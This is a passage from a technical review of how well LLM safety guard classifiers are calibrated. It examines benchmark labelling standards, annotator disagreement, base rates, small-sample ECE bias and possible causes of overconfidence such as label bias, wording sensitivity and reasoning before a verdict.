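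WildGuard's lead over Llama Guard 3 shrinks from 31 points under the strict standard to 3 under the loose one. The last row, calculated from the base rates, shows that F1 tends to fall as fewer items count as unsafe (50%, 37.5% and 25% here), but Llama Guard 3's score rises.

The error rates are more useful for calibration. If a guard flags a share $f$ of the prompts and a share $u$ is unsafe, then

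$$\text{error rate} = (f+u)(1-F_1)$$

The share $f$ of prompts that a given model flags is the same in every column. If Llama Guard 3 flags 20% of the prompts, its error rate is 36% under the strict standard and 20% under the loose one. Ding and colleagues don't give $f$, but the difference is at least 16 points for any value consistent with the F1 scores. For Qwen3Guard in strict mode, the error rate is instead higher under the loose standard, by at least 12 points.

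Relabeling the prompts doesn't change a guard's confidence. So if a guard is overconfident at every confidence level under both sets of labels, its ECE changes by as many points as its error rate. This change is larger than most of the differences between guards in the audits.

FlexBench's labels are also open to dispute. A language model proposed a category and severity for each item before people checked them, so its suggestions may have influenced their judgements. The annotators' labels matched the model's on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of replies. Many of the mismatches may be between neighbouring severities, which would change the safe-or-unsafe label under only one of the three standards.

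Ding and colleagues also trained a guard, FlexGuard, that outputs a risk score from 0 to 100. They call this score calibrated in the sense that it rises with severity, so a score of 60 doesn't mean that 60% of such items are unsafe. With thresholds tuned for each standard, FlexGuard's average F1 on the prompts is 81.8%, compared with 77.3% for the best competing model. Some of that lead probably comes from its training scores, which follow the same kind of severity rubric as FlexBench's labels.

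Two other projects support the same conclusion. *CourtGuard* (2026) rechecked PKU-SafeRLHF labels against a rubric based on the hazard categories of MLCommons, an industry consortium. Most of the labels that changed were for borderline replies, which presented facts neutrally but could still help someone do harm.

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds test sets from more than 150 published policies by having language models write examples that break a given rule. Llama Guard 4's F1 ranges from 5.3% on rules from the EU AI Act to 83.5% on cybersecurity rules. An operator in either field would learn little from one average calibration figure for such a guard.

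### What a single label hides

Suppose 60% of annotators would call a reply unsafe. If the dataset records one random annotator's answer, the calibrated unsafe probability is 0.60. If it records the majority of three, the probability is

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 \approx 0.65$$

If the label records the majority view of the whole population, and most people consider an item unsafe, the label is certainly "unsafe" and a guard that can predict that view should output 1. A lower score can therefore be calibrated or badly underconfident, depending on how the dataset's makers combined their annotators' answers.

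In the smaller release of BeaverTails, one crowdworker labelled each pair. The larger release has 333,963 annotations of 99,734 different pairs, and each annotation appears to have its own row. A guard tested on either release is therefore mostly predicting one person's label.

Disagreement between annotators limits how well any guard can score. If a share $q$ of annotators would call a reply unsafe, two random annotators agree with probability $1 - 2q(1-q)$. If we take 81.68% as the average of this probability, the average of $q(1-q)$ is 0.092. No guard could reach a lower Brier score than this against a single annotator's labels.

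A guard that always matched the majority judgment would still get between 10% and 18% of those labels wrong. The error would be 10% if the rate of disagreement is about the same for every reply, and 18% if people are unanimous on 63% of replies and evenly split on the rest. If this ideal guard reported 98% confidence on every reply, its ECE would be 8% to 16%.

No guard tested by Liu and colleagues or by Lek and colleagues has an ECE below 10% on BeaverTails. In the second study, BeaverTails has the highest average ECE, 20.2%, of the six datasets that contain both safe and unsafe items. Either the guards are weak on this kind of text, or the labels differ from the guards' policies and from each other.

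Disagreement between annotators could explain nearly all of Qwen3Guard's measured errors. Its F1 of 86.6% implies an error rate of 13% to 18%, about what the ideal guard would get. If so, its ECE of 12.0% would mean that it is overconfident about what any one annotator would say, even if most annotators would agree with it.

Llama Guard 3 gets about 27% of the labels wrong, so disagreement can't be the full explanation. At least nine in ten of those mistakes are replies that are labeled unsafe but that it passes. It still ranks the replies fairly well, with an AUPRC of 89.0% compared with 93.6% for Qwen3Guard, but its F1 is 19 points lower than Qwen3Guard's. This suggests that Llama Guard 3 mostly has a higher threshold for "unsafe", as we'd expect from a narrower policy.

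Llama Guard's excess error is therefore probably due more to its different policy than to an inability to recognise harm. To settle this, people would have to use Llama Guard's own policy to relabel the replies it missed.

One result suggests the labels are more consistent than the agreement figure implies. In the BeaverTails paper, Ji and colleagues trained a model on the smaller release, and it predicted the safety label correctly 95.6% of the time on test data, above the ceiling of about 90% for the ideal guard. But the training and test data consisted of comparisons between replies, and the same reply can appear in several comparisons, so the model may have seen some test replies during training.

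Disagreement can also disappear when researchers reduce labels to two. The Aegis test set has a "Needs Caution" label for uncertain cases, but an audit with two labels has to count them as safe or unsafe. If a guard gives such a prompt a 0.5 probability of being unsafe, that estimate may be accurate, but the audit won't treat it as accurate under either label.

A better test would compare a guard model's probability that an item is unsafe with the share of annotators who call it unsafe. Researchers could do this with the larger release of BeaverTails, which averages 3.3 annotations per pair, though so few annotations give only a rough estimate of the share. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji and colleagues plotted a model's harm score against human annotators' safety grades and found that the model's boundary between safe and unsafe matched the annotators'. But the harm score isn't a probability, so the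 plot can't show whether 90% of annotators call an item unsafe when a model gives it a probability of 0.9.

### Samples that differ from live traffic

Calibration is almost impossible to test on prompts that are all unsafe or all harmless. If researchers group predictions by unsafe probability, ECE on the unsafe-only SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench prompts equals 1 minus the guard's average unsafe probability, so it measures how strongly the guard flags harm. On PHTest's harmless prompts, ECE equals the average unsafe probability.

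Benchmarks that include both harmful and harmless items usually have a far higher share of harmful ones than an operator would see. The BeaverTails questions come from attempts to provoke a chatbot, and models wrote 77.6% of the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, often after being told to make them harmful. The BeaverTails texts are short, averaging 14 words for a question and 61 for a reply. One small chatbot from 2023 wrote all the replies.

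If the base rate changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ and nothing else does, a calibrated probability $p$ should become $p'$:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a score of 0.90 is calibrated on BeaverTails, where 55% of replies are unsafe. In the corpus of Mishra and colleagues, where 3.66% of replies are harmful, the same score should be corrected to 0.22. This assumes that safe replies are similar in both datasets. The true figure may be higher, because ordinary safe replies are probably easier to recognise than those in BeaverTails and would rarely score 0.90. An operator that doesn't know the base rate of harmful replies in its own traffic can't make this correction.

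### Training data related to the test

A guard can be much better at detecting harmful content in data related to its training set than in other data. Ding and colleagues trained a guard on PKU-SafeRLHF, and it reached an F1 of 90.7% on that dataset's test items, 73.9% on BeaverTails and 56.6% on the WildGuardMix replies.

Calibration doesn't follow this pattern in Liu and colleagues' results. On each developer's test prompts, the other developer's guards are better calibrated. Both Aegis Guards have a lower ECE than WildGuard on the WildGuardMix prompts. On the Aegis prompts, WildGuard has a lower ECE (12.0%) than the strict (16.4%) and lenient (22.6%) Aegis Guards.

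Familiar text may raise a guard's confidence more than its accuracy. This is hard to judge because the audit's ECEs and error rates conflict without explanation, but a guard clearly isn't guaranteed a low ECE on its own test set.

Training and test data can also overlap in less obvious ways. Lek and colleagues trained LLaDA-Guard on WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0 and left both out of their tests. However, they kept XSTest-Response, which WildGuard's developers made, and WildGuard has the best F1 on it. FlexGuard was trained on the same two training sets, and about a third of FlexBench's prompts come from those datasets' test sets. Ding and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but that doesn't remove similarities in topic or style.

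### Forty replies in fifteen bins

ECE is biased upward on small samples, even within a single bin. Suppose a perfectly calibrated guard classifies five replies, each with a confidence of 0.90. If it gets all five right (100%) or four right (80%), its accuracy differs from its confidence by ten percentage points. If it gets three right, the gap is thirty points. The gap is never zero, and it averages 11.8 points.

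The same calculation gives an expected ECE of about 15% for a perfectly calibrated guard if 40 replies fall evenly into the eight usable bins out of 15, with confidences at the middle of each bin. Most guards put more predictions in the top bin, which reduces the bias. With 28 of the 40 replies at a confidence of 0.98 and three in each of the next four bins down, the expected ECE is about 7%.

This upward bias in ECE matters most for Liu and colleagues' comparison of ten chatbots, which has only 33 to 69 replies from each. Llama Guard 2's ECE of 5.8% on Qwen's replies is no higher than a perfectly calibrated guard might get, but the first Llama Guard's 49.4% on Solar's replies is too high to be due to chance. The bias shrinks as the true error grows, because chance then rarely changes the sign of the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The largest errors in the comparison are therefore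 probably not much inflated.

Researchers can check whether chance alone could explain a measured expected calibration error (ECE) without collecting more data. They keep the guard's confidences, randomly mark each prediction right or wrong, with the probability of right equal to the guard's confidence, and calculate ECE. They repeat this a thousand times. If the measured ECE falls within the range of the simulated values, researchers can't conclude from the sample that the guard is miscalibrated.

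## What causes the miscalibration?

Researchers have proposed four causes of the miscalibration: a built-in bias toward one label, sensitivity to wording, training on a single verdict token, and reasoning written before the verdict. Each has some support, but none fully explains the miscalibration alone, and most of the experiments measured label changes or detection performance rather than calibration.

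Simple corrections reveal more about the cause, because each one works only on a particular form of error. They show that overly extreme scores cause part of the error and that much of the rest is a shift toward "safe" or "unsafe" that depends on the dataset, so the guards are not all overconfident in the same way.

### A built-in bias toward one label

To look for a built-in bias, Liu and colleagues prompted the guards first with a single space and then with the word "unsafe". The table shows the probability of "safe" in percent. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how many times higher the odds of "unsafe" were with the word than with the space.

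| Guard model | Blank prompt | The word "unsafe" | Increase in the odds of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5 | 18.2 | 14 times |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9 | 83.5 | 18 times |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5 | 53.1 | 8 times |
| Aegis Guard, strict | 29.4 | 9.5 | 4 times |
| Aegis Guard, lenient | 53.1 | 16.5 | 6 times |
| WildGuard | 99.5 | 92.0 | 17 times |

The paper concludes that one word without context can make many guards confidently predict "unsafe". This happened with three of the six guards (the first Llama Guard and both Aegis Guards). Llama Guard 3 ended up almost undecided, and the other two still labeled the word safe. The word changed WildGuard's odds twice as much as Llama Guard 3's, but WildGuard's probability of "safe" hardly moved because it started so close to 100%.

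A blank prompt is harmless, so a guard that strongly prefers "safe" for one isn't miscalibrated. WildGuard gives "safe" a probability of 99.5%, which is nearly right, while the strict Aegis Guard gives it 29.4%, which is wrong. Contextual calibration treats this preference as a bias and corrects for it, on the assumption that a guard should be undecided about a blank prompt. That assumption makes sense for tasks in which neither label suits empty text, but here "safe" clearly does.

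If the bias caused the miscalibration, removing it should lower the expected calibration error (ECE). The correction lowered the average ECE across all seven prompt sets for five of the six guards, by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. Without the two sets that contain only unsafe prompts, it lowered the average ECE only for the first Llama Guard (from 19.7% to 17.8%) and the strict Aegis Guard (from 19.7% to 15.2%). On responses, it also lowered ECE for only these two of the nine guards.

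The correction can fail, as it does with WildGuard. The model's answer to a blank prompt suggests a bias toward "safe", so the correction pushes its scores toward "unsafe". But on real text, WildGuard already flags many harmless prompts that look dangerous, and the correction pushes their scores further in the wrong direction.

The bias seems to cause part of the strict Aegis Guard's miscalibration. Before the correction, its ECE differed from the lenient version's by more than 14 points on some datasets. Afterwards, the difference was at most 2.3 points on all eleven. The two versions therefore seem to differ mainly by a constant shift in their scores. But the lenient version has almost no bias on a blank prompt, and its average ECE on prompts is still 22.0%, so a guard can be badly calibrated without this bias.

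### Sensitivity to wording

A guard's score may also depend on how a reply is worded instead of what it means. In an example from Pinneri and Louizos, the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." got a 98% probability of being safe, while the refusal "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." got 41%.

To measure this, they had a language model paraphrase chatbot replies and discard paraphrases whose meaning had changed. When a guard had given the original reply at least a 75% probability of being safe, at least one paraphrase got a different label less than 1% of the time, compared with 36% to 75% of the time, depending on the guard, when it had given the original at least a 75% probability of being unsafe.

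The high rates call for some caution because figures as round as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that the "unsafe" group contained few replies. Some paraphrases also changed the meaning. On sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs the filtering model accepted were true paraphrases, although a stricter cutoff raised this above 90%. In one published example, "Don't let anyone in." became "Prevent any unauthorized access.", and Llama Guard 3's probability of "safe" rose from 21% to 90%. That rise may be reasonable, since the second sentence allows authorized visitors.

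If two replies mean the same thing, a guard that labels them differently must be wrong about one of them. But a guard whose labels vary with the wording could still be calibrated if it gave those labels low confidence.

Pinneri and Louizos's training on reworded replies offers a better test of cause, because it reduces the sensitivity and shows what happens to ECE. It minimizes the average gap between each version's score and a shared target:

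$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i-\hat p|$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that version $i$ is safe, and $\hat p$ is the target for all $n$ versions. The training needs no safety labels. The researchers tried the mean and the median of the scores as targets, but preferred a target that depends on how the scores are spread. If a few versions look much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, which is close to the less safe majority. If a few look much less safe, it is the 75th percentile. In all other cases, it is about the 40th.

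The table gives ECE on BeaverTails in percent. (The figures differ by up to half a point from those in the same paper's temperature-scaling results.)

| Guard model | Before training | Mean target | Median target | Preferred target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 28.3 | 26.2 | 28.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 25.6 | 22.9 | 24.9 | 18.3 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 4.7 | 13.7 | 12.0 | 8.9 |
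| Granite Guardian 8B | 8.7 | 10.1 | 10.3 | 12.7 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 48.3 | 44.4 | 47.6 | 42.3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 48.3 | 46.4 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| Average | 27.3 | 27.3 | 28.7 | 24.2 |

With the preferred target, ECE fell by 35% for the small Llama Guard 3 and 28% for the large one, but it rose for both Granite Guardian models.

Sensitivity to wording does not seem to be the main cause, because the training that made labels most consistent did not produce the best calibration. The mean target usually led to the fewest changed labels. For the smaller guards, only 3% of the replies with middling scores had a paraphrase with a different label, compared with 32% for the preferred target. Yet the mean target left the average ECE at 27.3%. Pinneri and Louizos explain that it pushed scores toward "safe", so the guards became consistent partly by labeling almost everything safe.

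A simpler explanation is that the training made scores less extreme. After training with the preferred target, the best temperature for the Llama Guards fell from at least 5 to about 3. Less extreme scores improve calibration in overconfident guards like these. The Granite Guardians' best temperatures were already close to 1, so the same training probably made them underconfident.

Temperature scaling changes a guard's confidence but not the labels it assigns at a threshold of 0.5. For the large Llama Guard 3, 59% of the replies labelled unsafe had a paraphrase labelled safe, both before and after scaling. Pinneri and Louizos describe a two-way link between consistency and calibration because scaling reduced the rate at which paraphrasing changed labels within some confidence ranges. That reduction came only from replies moving between ranges, so it isn't evidence that better calibration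 makes a guard less sensitive to wording.

### Training on a single verdict token

Lek and colleagues attribute the miscalibration to the way developers usually train guards. The training rewards a guard only for putting probability on the right verdict token, so the guard can rely on any feature that separates the safe training examples from the unsafe ones. For example, it could learn to associate the phrase "credit card details" with "unsafe" and give that verdict with near certainty whenever the phrase appears, whatever the rest of the message means.

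To test this, the researchers revealed a request for credit card details from left to right and recalculated the unsafe probability after each piece. The verdict-token guards' scores jumped when the phrase about credit card details appeared, and moving that phrase could reverse the verdict. When the researchers revealed XSTest prompts 10% at a time, these guards often went from a low unsafe probability to near certainty in one step. The scores of the researchers' own LLaDA-Guard rose more gradually.

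A sudden jump can be correct, though. After "how to kill a", the next word may show whether the user means a mosquito or a neighbour, and a good guard's score should change sharply. To test calibration, researchers would have to compare the guard's score for each opening with the share of prompts beginning that way that are unsafe. The jumps show that the guards react strongly to short phrases, but not that their final probabilities are too high.

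Another experiment placed a harmful phrase at the start, middle or end of a prompt and added increasing amounts of harmless filler. Several guards' F1 scores dropped sharply when the phrase came early in a long prompt, while LLaDA-Guard's stayed close to its highest score. This is also evidence about detection rather than calibration.

LLaDA-Guard avoids the verdict token by comparing how well each label explains the text. It is built on a masked diffusion model, a language model that learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. To score a text $x$ under a label $y$, it hides a random selection of tokens and checks how probable the true tokens are, given the visible ones and the label:

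$$\hat\ell(x \mid y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|x|}{|S_k|}\sum_{i\in S_k}\log p(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens}, y)$$

$K$ is the number of random selections and $S_k$ is the set of tokens hidden in selection $k$. The factor $|x|/|S_k|$ scales the result up to the full length of the text. The score $s$ is the result for "unsafe" minus the result for "safe", and the unsafe probability is $1/(1+e^{-s})$.

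For example, suppose the guard hides 3 tokens of a 20-token prompt, and their log probabilities add up to −6.0 if the label is "unsafe" and −6.3 if it is "safe". The difference of 0.3, multiplied by 20/3, gives $s = 2$ and an unsafe probability of 0.88. In the main tests, the guard hid 15% of the tokens and averaged over three selections. To judge a reply, it hides only parts of the reply and keeps the user's message visible. This may help explain why it has less prompt leakage than most other guards.

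LLaDA-Guard has the lowest average ECE in the study, but its scoring method may not be the reason. It also has a different underlying model and its own training set of 40,000 examples, and it averages several estimates. Averaging more estimates consistently lowered ECE on validation data, which may explain some of its advantage. Besides a reward for reconstructing the text, its training still includes a standard classification loss on the "safe" and "unsafe" labels.

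Lek and colleagues compared the two scoring methods using the same model weights. Across five datasets, comparing the labels' explanations gave an average F1 about 4 points higher and an AUPRC nearly 3 points higher than reading a verdict token. They report no ECE for the verdict-token version, so the comparison doesn't show what causes the miscalibration.

An ECE figure wouldn't settle the question either, because the model was trained for the reconstruction method. The verdict-token version might do badly only because the model was never trained to write verdicts. A fair test would train the same model twice on the same data, once for each method, and compare the ECEs.

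Other results in the study make it unlikely that verdict tokens are the whole cause. On SafeRLHF, NemoGuard (3.8%) and the 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian (4.3%) both use verdict tokens, yet have a lower ECE than LLaDA-Guard (4.8%).

### Reasoning before the verdict

Some newer guards write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. The one tested in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* put nearly all of its scores at zero or one. ResponseGuard, the study's own guard, gives a probability directly and had an ECE of 4.3%.

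The study gives no ECE for the reasoning guard. But ResponseGuard was wrong on 17.2% of cases, and a guard that made as many mistakes with complete confidence would have an ECE of 17.2%, four times ResponseGuard's ECE. ResponseGuard's confidence also helps identify its mistakes. Its error rate fell to 5.5% when the researcher excluded the half of cases it was least confident about.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two guards have different underlying models and training objectives. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) came closer by testing models with and without written reasoning. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to classify prompts and replies. Reasoning made it more accurate overall, but at a threshold that flagged only 1% of safe items, it caught 13.8% of the unsafe ones with reasoning and 40.0% without.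 Most of its scores were below 10% or above 90% with reasoning, while more of them were between 30% and 70% without it.

The researchers also interrupted the reasoning after each token to see what verdict the model would give. For one harmless prompt, the unsafe probability rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. The average over all false alarms also rose steadily, but this is partly a selection effect, because an item counts as a false alarm only if its final score is above 50%. The difference between scores with and without reasoning is stronger evidence because it covers all items.

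Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration. But the fine-tuned model was right only 80.6% of the time with reasoning, so its ECE would have been about 19% if all its scores had been zero or one.

Reasoning could make scores more extreme without changing the verdict. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), Na trained a small Llama model with and without reasoning and got almost the same F1, 81.35% and 81.42%. When a reasoning guard rewrote its reasoning for the same input, its verdict changed only about 5% of the time. A simple classifier applied to the guard's internal state gave about the same probability of harm early in the reasoning as at the end (0.67), so the verdict seems to have been fixed before the guard wrote the reasoning.

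This fits the rising scores that Chegini and colleagues found. A model that has just written an argument for "unsafe" can easily predict that the next word is "unsafe", so the probability of that word approaches 1 even if the argument is wrong. Averaging the verdicts from several rounds of reasoning probably wouldn't help much, since nearly all of them would agree.

Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard don't write any reasoning before the verdict, so reasoning can't explain their errors. Llama Guard 3's average confidence on BeaverTails is still about 98%.

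### Overconfidence in the underlying model

Developers build guards from general-purpose language models, which may already be overconfident. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes evidence that common methods for aligning chat models, such as training on human preferences, may hurt the models' calibration.

Hu found strong overconfidence in general-purpose models used as moderators. The best scaling temperatures for four of them ranged from 5.9 to 9.0. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest temperature, 9.0, and an ECE of 36.8% before scaling. Llama Guard 3, which is based on Llama 3.1, had an ECE of 15.5% in the same audit. Guard training may therefore have reduced the overconfidence instead of creating it. But the developers may have started from a version of Llama 3.1 without chat training. Measuring the same starting model before and after guard training would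 show whether guard training reduced the overconfidence.

### What the corrections show about the error

Temperature scaling assumes that all scores are too extreme, or not extreme enough, by the same factor, while contextual calibration assumes that they are all shifted toward one label by the same amount. If either assumption described a guard's error well, that method would work on every dataset.

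Neither does for Llama Guard 3. The table gives its ECE in percent from the audit by Liu and colleagues, who fitted the temperature on XSTest.

| Prompt set | Unsafe prompts in the set | No correction | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 13% | 14.5 | 15.2 | 21.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 31% | 13.9 | 16.0 | 28.3 |
| WildGuardMix | 44% | 20.5 | 20.4 | 15.0 |
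| XSTest | 44% | 13.9 | 11.5 | 8.0 |
| Aegis | 65% | 33.4 | 30.6 | 26.3 |
| HarmBench | 100% | 8.8 | 9.8 | 4.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 7.6 | 9.3 | 4.1 |
| Average | – | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 |

Temperature scaling raised ECE on four datasets and lowered it on three. Even on XSTest, which was used to fit the temperature, it lowered ECE by only about a sixth.

Contextual calibration multiplies Llama Guard 3's odds of "unsafe" by about 9.5. It raised ECE on the two sets with the fewest unsafe prompts and lowered it on the other five. Differences in base rate alone could produce this pattern. The odds that a prompt is unsafe are about 13 times higher in the Aegis set than in ToxicChat. If the sets differed in nothing else, a model calibrated on ToxicChat would need its odds multiplied by about 13 to be calibrated on Aegis, so no fixed correction could calibrate it on both.

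The results of batch calibration, another correction that Liu and colleagues tried, support the same conclusion. This method estimates a guard's bias from its average prediction on the test set, in effect assuming that safe and unsafe items are equally common. It raised the average ECE on prompts for all six guards. On SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is unsafe, WildGuard's ECE rose from 4.4% to 25.2% because the correction treated its mostly correct "unsafe" verdicts as bias.

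Fitting the temperature on WildGuardMix's own training data works better. It reduced ECE on the WildGuardMix test prompts from 20.5% to 16.4% for Llama Guard 3, and from 28.6% and 26.8% to 19.9% for both earlier Llama Guards. Overly extreme scores therefore cause some of the error, but 70% to 80% of it remained after this correction.

The calibration error that remains after temperature scaling may be smaller than reported. Liu and colleagues allowed no temperature above 5, and all four general-purpose models in Hu's results needed a higher one. If the Llama Guards did too, the limit prevented a full correction. Some of the audit's ECEs also conflict with its error rates, so the direction of each change is more reliable than its size.

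In Hu's results, temperature scaling left three of those models with an ECE between 3.7% and 5.1%, but Llama 3.1 8B still had an ECE of 11.8%. That model flags most benign items, and adjusting the temperature doesn't change which items a model flags.

Researchers could separate the two kinds of error by applying Platt scaling to each dataset and comparing the fitted slopes $a$ and offsets $b$:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}+b$$

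Here $p$ is the guard's probability that the content is unsafe, and $p'$ is the corrected probability. If $a$ were well below 1 on every dataset, the guard's scores would be too extreme in general, and developers could correct this before release. If $b$ were positive on some datasets and negative on others, the error it corrects would come from differences in base rates and in definitions of "unsafe". Only an operator with labelled examples of its own traffic could correct that error.
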